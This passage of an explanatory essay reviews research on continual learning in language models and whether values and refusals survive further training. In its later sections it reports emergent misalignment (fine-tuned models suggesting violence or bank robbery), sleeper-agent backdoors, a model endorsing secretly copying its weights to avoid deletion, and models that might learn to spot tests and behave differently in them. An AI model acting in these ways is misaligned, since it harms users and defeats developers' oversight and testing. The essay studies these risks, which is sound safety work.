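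This roughly reproduces the safe case in the two-weight network, where examples with no active input in common can't affect each other.

In their main test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. Training updated at most 500 slots per batch. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with low-rank adaptation and 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. These are relative losses, so a score of 20 would fall to 2.2, 5.8 and 17.8.

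In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, each rewritten in several ways. All three methods reached the same score on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again forgot much less.

Part of the advantage came from the optimiser, because the sparse method used plain gradient descent while the others used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. The model with the memory layer also started with better scores, and it had that layer throughout pretraining, whereas most existing models have no such layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to a model after pretraining and also reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

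Both papers focus on recalling facts, which suits a table of slots. A new skill may require changes to the way many layers work together, and a few hundred slots in one layer may not be enough for that.

### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a range of learning speeds instead of two, and describes each part of a network by how often it updates. In a released language model, attention adapts to every new token, which the paper treats as an infinite frequency. The feedforward layers never change, so their frequency is zero. The paper compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new long-term memories.

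Behrouz and colleagues' remedy is a "continuum memory system", which replaces each feedforward layer with several blocks that update at different rates. As the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains, each block keeps its weights fixed for a set number of tokens while it accumulates updates, then applies them all at once. If three blocks update every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, they change 100 times, 10 times and once over a text of 10,000 tokens. The fast block adapts quickly but also forgets quickly, while the slow one retains what persists across the text. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the blocks form a loop that lets the model partly recover what it has forgotten.

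Hope, the test model, combines this system with a memory that replaces attention. The memory's weights change as the model processes text, and the model also learns how strongly to write to the memory and how fast to let it fade.

The parallel with the brain is incomplete. Behrouz and colleagues distinguish a quick consolidation of memories soon after learning from a later one, when the brain replays recent experience during sleep, but they address only the quick one. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, this replay lets the neocortex learn new things without damaging old memories.

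The most relevant experiment tests a model that keeps ordinary attention and replaces only the feedforward layers. According to the *Overhang* essay, the researchers converted a Llama 3 model this way and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. It then had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text in its context. With in-context learning alone, a standard model lost much of its Manchu when it went on to learn Kalamang, so later text in the context can interfere with earlier text even when no weights change. Each added speed of memory restored some of the lost Manchu, and with three speeds the model came close to the score it reached when it learned only one language.

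The largest Hope model in the experiments had 1.3 billion weights, and transformers with ordinary attention still did better at recalling details from short texts. Such models are also expensive to serve, because companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which would be hard if each user's conversation changed the weights. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, told IBM's news site that the results don't solve the problem of forgetting, and that users trust a model partly because its behaviour stays consistent over time.

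### Fast-Slow Training

The fast part doesn't have to consist of weights. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use the prompt as the fast part and all the model's weights as the slow part. Tiwari and colleagues presented the method, Fast-Slow Training, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It repeats this cycle:

1. An existing method called GEPA tries out prompts on the next training questions. A second language model, which stays frozen, criticises the resulting answers in words and proposes better prompts.
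2. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different questions.
3. The main model takes six steps of reinforcement learning. For each question, it writes the same number of answers under each prompt, and training rewards each answer relative to the average for that question.

Suppose the model writes two answers under each of four prompts, and only the two under the first prompt are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Reinforcement learning can then make the correct answers found with the first prompt more likely. If all eight answers were wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing.

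Fast-Slow Training helped with a puzzle that the model almost never solved at first, which was to find a path between two points in a network of labelled points. It began to succeed after about 50 steps, while reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250. Written feedback can identify where a path went wrong, while a score only indicates that it is wrong.

The main experiments used Qwen models with 8 billion weights. The table shows the accuracy each method was approaching, estimated from a fitted curve. It also shows how many times fewer steps Fast-Slow Training needed to match the best result of reinforcement learning alone.

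| Task | Reinforcement learning | Fast-Slow Training | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3 times |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3 times |

The steps are those of reinforcement learning, and the search for prompts takes additional computation.

How much each part contributes depends on the task. In checking claims, the trained weights alone reached 11.6 per cent and the improved prompts alone reached 10.6, but together they reached 21.2. In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement came from the weights.

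The model's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's, with up to 70 per cent less KL divergence at the same accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues expect this to reduce forgetting, based on *RL's Razor*. But the two methods scored about the same in the main comparison on other kinds of task, so the direct evidence for less forgetting is weaker than the lower divergence suggests.

The evidence on plasticity is stronger. The researchers trained models on mathematics with each method, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train both models to check claims. The model from Fast-Slow Training learned the new task almost as well as a model that had skipped the mathematics training. The other model's accuracy fell to nearly zero within 40 steps and stayed there. When the first task was physics, the gap was much smaller, at 24.2 against 19.9 per cent.

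In another run, the task changed every 200 steps. Both methods started the second task, predicting a program's output, at 18.5 per cent accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone peaked at 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training finished at 39.8 per cent.

### Whether context can replace new weights

A system could perhaps do all of its learning through prompts, rather than only half. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) already counts revising prompts and rule files as continual learning. Users of coding tools such as Cursor, for example, keep a file of instructions for the model and rewrite it as the project changes.

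Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how the brain learns, argued in March 2026 that this can't replace what he calls "real" continual learning. His standard is what people achieve over years, such as becoming an expert in a new career or founding a new science. The argument has three premises:

1. A network with frozen weights can represent a new concept only in its activations, which it computes from the text in its context.
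2. In a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of steps that can build on each other is limited.
3. The concepts of a whole new field build on each other, and understanding them from scratch takes more steps than one pass allows.

He concludes that a frozen network can't come to understand a whole new field, however many textbooks its context contains.

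Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs 20 of them to work out each concept from the one before. In one pass it can work out three concepts, such as vectors, matrices and matrix multiplication, but not a fourth, such as eigenvectors. A longer context lets the network process more text in parallel but doesn't add layers.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A person with the same books would also understand little on the first day, but after some weeks of study the sentences would make sense to her, because her brain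 would have changed.

He accepts that a frozen model may be able to match what people learn in a minute, since in-context learning can imitate a few steps of training. But he doubts that fixed weights could imitate millions of steps, each building on the last.

The main reply is that a language model can write down intermediate results and read them back, so writing 1,000 tokens allows far more successive steps of computation than a single pass. For example, a model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it processes text, and build on that explanation later.

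A related reply is that a model can draw new knowledge from cached activations instead of changed weights. As a model processes a text, the software stores some of each layer's activations for every token, and later passes use them. When the model predicts the next token, it makes little difference in principle which source the knowledge comes from. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might teach a model to use its cache as a source of new knowledge.

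Byrnes answers that anything the model writes is only more textbook material for it to read. The model has to interpret that material in each new pass with the same weights and number of layers, and he doubts that any text would let such a model understand eigenvectors in one pass. The cache has a similar limit, because what the model stores at layer 50 is available only to the late layers of later passes. An insight stored there can reach the early layers only through the words the model writes.

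Byrnes grants that a model writing notes to itself could in theory carry out any computation, so the disagreement is about what models can learn to do in practice. This depends mainly on whether a good explanation can shorten the chain of steps needed to understand an idea. If the 60-layer network can write an explanation of matrix multiplication that later passes can process in 5 layers, it has 55 left for eigenvectors, but if later passes need all 60 again, the explanation hasn't helped. People often shorten such chains by finding better definitions, but they also practise using those definitions, which changes their brains. The critic who made this argument agreed that current models were bad at this and claimed only that further training could plausibly make them better.

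Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. A model can learn Kalamang from text in its context, which shows that it can use material it has hardly seen before. But this is a much easier test, because a new language mostly gives new names to familiar things, while linear algebra would introduce concepts the model lacks.

### The practical case for notes

Most jobs don't require a model to learn a new science. A model that answers a company's phones needs information about the company's products, customers and habits, all of which can be written down. People who favour using notes therefore propose that the model finish each task by writing a few short reminders, which stay in its context, and longer documents, which it can look up.

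Suppose a model can process a million tokens at once and reserves half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of reminders after each, the other half will last 50 days. By then the model could shorten the old reminders, or a newer model could take them over. A company that had trained its own weights instead would have to repeat the training on the newer model.

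Notes often work badly because they are hard to write. The model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know and when the copy would need it. Developers could train this skill directly by giving the notes to a fresh copy and rewarding the writer for how well the copy does, with a small penalty for length. They would have to include some tasks unrelated to the notes, so that the copy also learns when to ignore them.

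The *Overhang* essay takes this case seriously but gives reasons to doubt it. Finding the right detail among millions of tokens is difficult, and in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while training could form new ones. This is close to Byrnes's view, but the model's existing concepts are still enough for a great deal of ordinary work.

### Eight methods under one protocol

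*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Most of the experiments took the same Qwen model, with 8 billion weights and its reasoning mode off, through a sequence of stages. After each stage, the model was tested on all of them. The methods differ in what they pass on to the next stage.

| Method | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| GEPA | An improved prompt |
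| ACE | A playbook of written advice |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All the weights |
| Self-distillation | All the weights, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
| GRPO | All the weights, after reinforcement learning |
| SDPO | All the weights, after training on better and worse answers of its own |
| Cartridges | A frozen model, with a new block of trained cache for each stage |
| In-place test-time training | Weights that adapt to each input and then reset |

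The first test covered software tool use, financial calculations and biology, in that order, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished at or above the original model's level on all three tasks. The two compression methods, Cartridges and in-place test-time training, learned little.

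This test puts prompts at a disadvantage. GEPA had to turn its finance prompt into a biology prompt, but a developer could keep both and choose between them, as with adapters. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so some of the lost points may reflect a change in format rather than lost ability.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and 50 that had not. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The paper concludes that methods that retain old beliefs can corrupt facts that should have stayed the same.

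A cleaner version of the test in the appendix undermines that conclusion. The researchers removed the many Wikipedia changes that affected only format, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this version, self-distillation preserved the unchanged facts but didn't learn the new ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model, and lost little or nothing on the unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning therefore still looks better for updating facts, but the gain is small and comes from a single run.

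In the third test, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report, with one stage for each year from 2015 to 2020. Guessing gives about 50 per cent. Accuracy on future years fell with both prompt methods and with GRPO, while self-distillation reached about 62 per cent. But each year's test set had only 50 reports, and by the end of the sequence only one future year was left. With 50 reports, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the 62 per cent could be due to chance.

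In the last test, models carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. On three-step chains, ACE's playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, and fine-tuning raised the smaller model's from zero to 40 per cent. These results don't show which method is better, because the models differed in size and the smaller one learned from 1,360 successful attempts by a stronger model, while ACE had fewer than about 30 chains to learn from.

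The same program also provided a small test of long context. Without any training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can process a million tokens, completed 7 per cent of the three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which can process only 128,000, completed 30 per cent. The models differ in many other ways, but a large context window was not enough by itself to complete most of the chains.

The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. The evidence covers two ways of writing prompts, mostly with one fairly small model, and the weight-training methods had only about 16 steps per stage in the first three tests. The comparison omits adapters kept separately for each task, sparse memory fine-tuning, Hope, and methods that train prompts and weights together. It also omits a strong model that maintains and searches a large set of notes, which is what supporters of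 notes have in mind. None of the tasks requires a chain of new concepts, so the paper doesn't test Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra.

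## Whether values and refusals survive further training

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way by default across many situations, such as answering honestly or refusing harmful requests, whereas a skill is an ability the model may or may not use. A model that lies about a fact may still know it, and one that helps with a fraud may know no more about fraud than one that refuses. Further training can therefore change a model's dispositions without changing its scores on tests of skill.

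*InstructReplay* (2026) reports a harmless change that a knowledge test did not detect. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on 9,600 questions with short factual answers. Scores then fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that required a written answer, but stayed within three points of the original on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The models had become terse and often ignored instructions about the form of an answer, but the MMLU score depended only on the probabilities they gave to the options. Attitudes can also shift without a knowledge test detecting it. In one comparison in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), a measure of whether models expected negative treatment rose by 10 to 12 points across five training runs. Accuracy on factual questions fell by 1.5 to 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

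Even a test of the disposition itself can miss a change. Such a test estimates an average over situations s:

tendency = Σ P(s) × P(behaviour | s)

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, whether users make them directly or present them as fiction. After further training, it refuses 99 per cent of the direct requests and 81 per cent of those presented as fiction. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall refusal rate is still 90 per cent.

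### The drift argument

Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, asks in the title of a post, *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* A model is misaligned if its dispositions differ from those its developers intended. The case for answering yes goes like this:

1. Each update changes some behaviour in ways that nobody selected for.
2. The dispositions developers want are a small target among all those a model could have, so most such changes lead away from them.
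3. Tests catch only some of the deviations.

Over many updates, the deviations that tests miss add up, and the model becomes misaligned without anyone intending it.

This argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and each of its premises can be disputed. One reply to the first is that updates aren't random, since developers choose the training data and on-policy training keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. But developers can't always foresee what their data will do. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* notes that values are interrelated, so training a model in one can change its behaviour on another, and training it in some values can make it more inclined to flatter users.

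Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a case in which Anthropic linked increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a training dataset on business skills. They also built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, which found 6,575. When they showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets, the researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing and 86 per cent for a frontier language model. Because the search looked specifically for surprising effects, the number of datasets it found is weak evidence of how often ordinary data have them. Some of the effects may also be small, since a dataset qualified if it raised the behaviour clearly above its original rate and at least three test responses showed it.

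The reply to the second premise is that good values may be easier to reach through training than they seem. If honesty, care and the refusal of harmful requests tend to occur together in the characters a model has learned from text, training needs only to select one such character, rather than set each disposition separately. But dishonesty and cruelty may also occur together, which would make a bad character just as easy to select.

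On the third premise, tests needn't catch every deviation if something keeps pulling the model back. Suppose each update moves a disposition by one unit in a random direction. After 100 updates, its typical distance from the start is 10 units and still growing. If corrective training removes a tenth of the existing deviation before each update, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3 units. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether such a pull exists and whether it is towards the dispositions developers want.

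### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour more broadly comes from Jan Betley and colleagues. In 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

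Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same kinds of question. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to get money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

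The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training activated something the model had already learned. Prior safety training made no meaningful difference to the effect when the models learned from examples, but weakened it in reinforcement learning.

Rates of misalignment vary widely with the data and the model. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent ones 99 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data themselves, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but with code, 75 per cent of the data had to be bad.

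To measure these rates, researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object that many studies use about fifty questions, and some fewer than ten, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. The rate also depends on the judge and the thresholds, and it can include answers that reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment.

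The study's own benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out questions from the field of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. The study fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen training sets and also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the effect does not come from fine-tuning alone. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Each combination of model and data was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

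### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A model can lower its loss on insecure code by learning to write insecure code or by becoming the kind of assistant that would deceive its users. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* calls these narrow and broad learning.

A simplified calculation shows why the broad route may be easy. Suppose a model treats its character as 99 per cent likely to be helpful and 1 per cent likely to be malicious. A helpful character writes insecure code 2 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the probability of the malicious character to 23 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but it strengthens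 whatever makes the training answers more likely.

To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on the test questions after fine-tuning. They then tested each by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations h:

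h ← h + αd

Steering the original model toward the most influential feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In ordinary text, the feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

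This is strong evidence that the features can control the behaviour, but other causes may contribute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than only shifting it towards a bad one. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers in other roles. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift between characters would be enough to explain the effect. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions implied by the training data or to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that the explanations are based on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

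All of these explanations allow the damage to be uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's activations on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how it would answer afterwards. Where the misalignment appears therefore depends on both the existing model and the new data.

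### How easily training reverses it

When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour declined, though some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data may thus suppress the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned. (The difference between erased and inaccessible behaviour matters here too.)

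Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that models recover from misalignment as easily as they appear to. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared.

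The experiment shows that a model's resistance to harmful training can come from a superficial feature of the data, but it used one model and mainly one dataset, and it doesn't show that length explains the recovery at OpenAI. A low score after corrective training can also be misleading. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some countermeasures produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the context resembled the harmful training.

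### When new facts change conduct

A model that keeps learning after deployment will mostly learn facts, which seems less risky than learning bad advice. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) tested an invented fact with moral consequences: that in 2027 a research consortium had found that advanced AI systems with long-term memory were moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents, from news articles to patent claims, that treated this as true, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on them.

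The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that stole money from its user and claimed it was owed payment for degrading work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38 per cent. A summary of the invented finding in the original model's prompt had an even larger effect, so this change in conduct didn't require changing the model's weights.

Juggins also had another language model question the trained model in seven scenarios. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model behaved very differently from the original. It called itself a moral person, although the invented finding covered only other systems, and it endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. It still described disabling its shutdown as wrong. In five workplace scenarios, including one about blackmail and one about deleting another AI, it behaved much like the original.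 The remaining scenario was hard to interpret because the trained model had begun to invent the results of software tools.

Each scenario had only four or five runs per model. The bad scores in the welfare interview also came partly from arguments about whether the consortium existed, because the questioner didn't know about the experiment. The safest conclusion is that a new fact can change a model's behaviour in situations that prompt the model to recall it. Mentions of 2027 or long-term memory seemed to prompt recall, but many moral conflicts between people and AIs did not.

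The model's values may not have changed. If it already gave weight to the interests of moral persons, it may only have learned that AIs are among them. A developer who wants the model to accept deletion has the same practical problem either way.

Training a model on new facts can also affect its honesty indirectly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on familiar facts outside the fine-tuning data fell by about 15 points as it learned unfamiliar ones, but stayed stable when the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that training on falsehoods made it harder to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Both effects could lead a model to say more false things without making it more willing to deceive.

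### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a property it calls elasticity. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it returns to that behaviour when further training works against the alignment.

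Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. It imagines a model that has to compress a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and a few new data. As the amount of new data grows, the model compresses both older sets less well, but the smaller set suffers more:

loss of fit on a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

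If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining set changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The experiments matter more than the formula because the theory assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning usually uses only the new data. The theory also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation.

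To test resistance, researchers saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1. However, the two directions used different answers as targets, so the gap may only reflect that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

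The evidence for rebound is more direct. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline then levelled off. Experiments with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in versions of a small model that had been pretrained for longer.

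*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that training examples with large gradients do the most to return an aligned model towards its behaviour before alignment. These are the examples where the target differs most from what the aligned model would say.

Elasticity would provide the pull that the drift argument leaves out, but it would pull a model toward its pretrained behaviour, which is not necessarily desirable. Pretraining text depicts villains as well as honest people, and a pretrained model does not generally refuse harmful requests, so returning to that behaviour would undo much of what alignment training had added.

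### Dispositions that last

Other experiments found that later training left dispositions largely unchanged. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on value-laden questions during supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Fine-tuning set the stances, and preference training with widely used datasets hardly changed them. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets expressed similar values, so they provided little signal for changing the stances. Preference training could override the earlier stances when the researchers built pairs of answers that expressed very different values.

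Unwanted behaviour can also survive further training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that deceptive behaviour they had deliberately trained into language models could persist through safety training. The result doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

These results are compatible with emergent misalignment and rebound, because a disposition changes only if the new training acts on it. Suppose a preference dataset pairs two answers about immigration that take the same position, one clear and one rambling. Favouring the clear answer makes the model write more clearly, but the effects on its position mostly cancel because both answers share that position. Training on insecure code seems to act on features that influence the model's behaviour in many other situations. Safety training may not change a bad behaviour if its examples never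 include the situations where that behaviour appears.

Whether a disposition survives also depends on how strongly the new training opposes it. The rebound experiments trained models on the exact opposite of what they had learned, as did the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which ten examples made a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. Neither result implies that 10,000 ordinary conversations about cooking would have the same effect. If one disposition survives further training, a developer therefore can't infer that another will, or that the same one will survive different data.

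### Safety tests of a model that keeps learning

Developers can retest a model after each round of training, before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that such tests go out of date if the weights keep changing during use. The argument rests on hypothetical cases, not an experiment.

Its example is CodeBot, an imagined programming assistant that learns from users' reactions. CodeBot refuses to write malware in pre-release tests. After release, some users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers, or learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously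 in them than in ordinary use.

A later model can differ from the tested one because its weights have changed. Finding out how far and how fast its behaviour would change requires empirical evidence that the CodeBot example can't provide. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that large changes are possible, but they used training data much worse than ordinary feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also accepts that continual learning at scale has not yet reached leading models.

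One of its proposed remedies is a limit on how far a model may move from the tested version before it must be retested. Choosing the measure would be difficult. Suppose a model's chance of refusing a certain dangerous request falls from 99 per cent to 1. Counting only the choice to refuse or comply, the KL divergence from the old model is 4.5 nats, which is very large. But if only one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, this adds 0.00045 nats to the average over all conversations. A model could easily lose an important refusal and still stay within a limit on average change.

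Repeated testing helps only if the model doesn't learn from the tests. The initiative also proposes keeping records of what the model has learned and using separate weights for safety and for new learning. However, freezing a circuit's weights doesn't always preserve the circuit's behaviour.

Another proposal is to monitor the circuits that produce refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's answers do. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, although the behavioural test detected no misalignment. But they already knew which feature to watch, and a healthy circuit can move to other attention heads, as the name movers did.

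### Three routes to value change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on language-model agents, describes three routes by which learning during use could change a model's goals and values.

The most immediate risk is that developers lose control over the training data. Before release, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. A model that keeps learning at work learns from whatever its job rewards. The article compares this to people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. Experiments on emergent misalignment support the concern that narrow rewards can have broad effects, but the comparison with human jobs is only an analogy. The article suggests giving the model a small amount of training in good character every day, which would provide the correction that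 the drift argument assumes is absent.

Values might also change through reflection. A model that wants to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and it might resolve them by adopting a simpler principle that covers both values. The article calls this value systematization and gives utilitarianism as a human example, since utilitarians derive many ordinary moral judgements from the single aim of maximising welfare. Such a principle can lead a person to care about animals too, but an extreme version can justify atrocities. A model that keeps learning could retain such a conclusion beyond a single conversation. The article acknowledges that researchers disagree about what would trigger such a change.

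Finally, values could spread between copies of a model. If many copies share a memory or their weight updates, one copy's conclusions can reach all the others. Values that favour gaining influence might spread most, because they give a copy a reason to influence future ones. Some chatbot personas have already encouraged users to post text online that would recreate the persona elsewhere. These cases are evidence that values can spread indirectly through people, but not that they spread through shared weights.

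The three routes could reinforce each other. A model might learn a bad habit while working, generalise it into a principle through reflection, and pass that principle on. No experiment in the article demonstrates this whole sequence.

The danger depends on how the system stores what it learns. Notes are easier to inspect than changed weights, but a system whose character consists mostly of text files could copy itself more easily than one that had to copy its weights. Large, unreadable weight updates are still more dangerous, according to the article. Companies are somewhat unlikely to release models with such updates to the general public, according to the same article, but developers of open models will probably do so once the technology is widespread.

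Continual learning could also make bad conduct easier to correct. When a model misbehaves in a situation its developers hadn't foreseen, they could retrain it quickly instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. But the article leaves open whether methods that teach a model new skills well would correct its values equally well.
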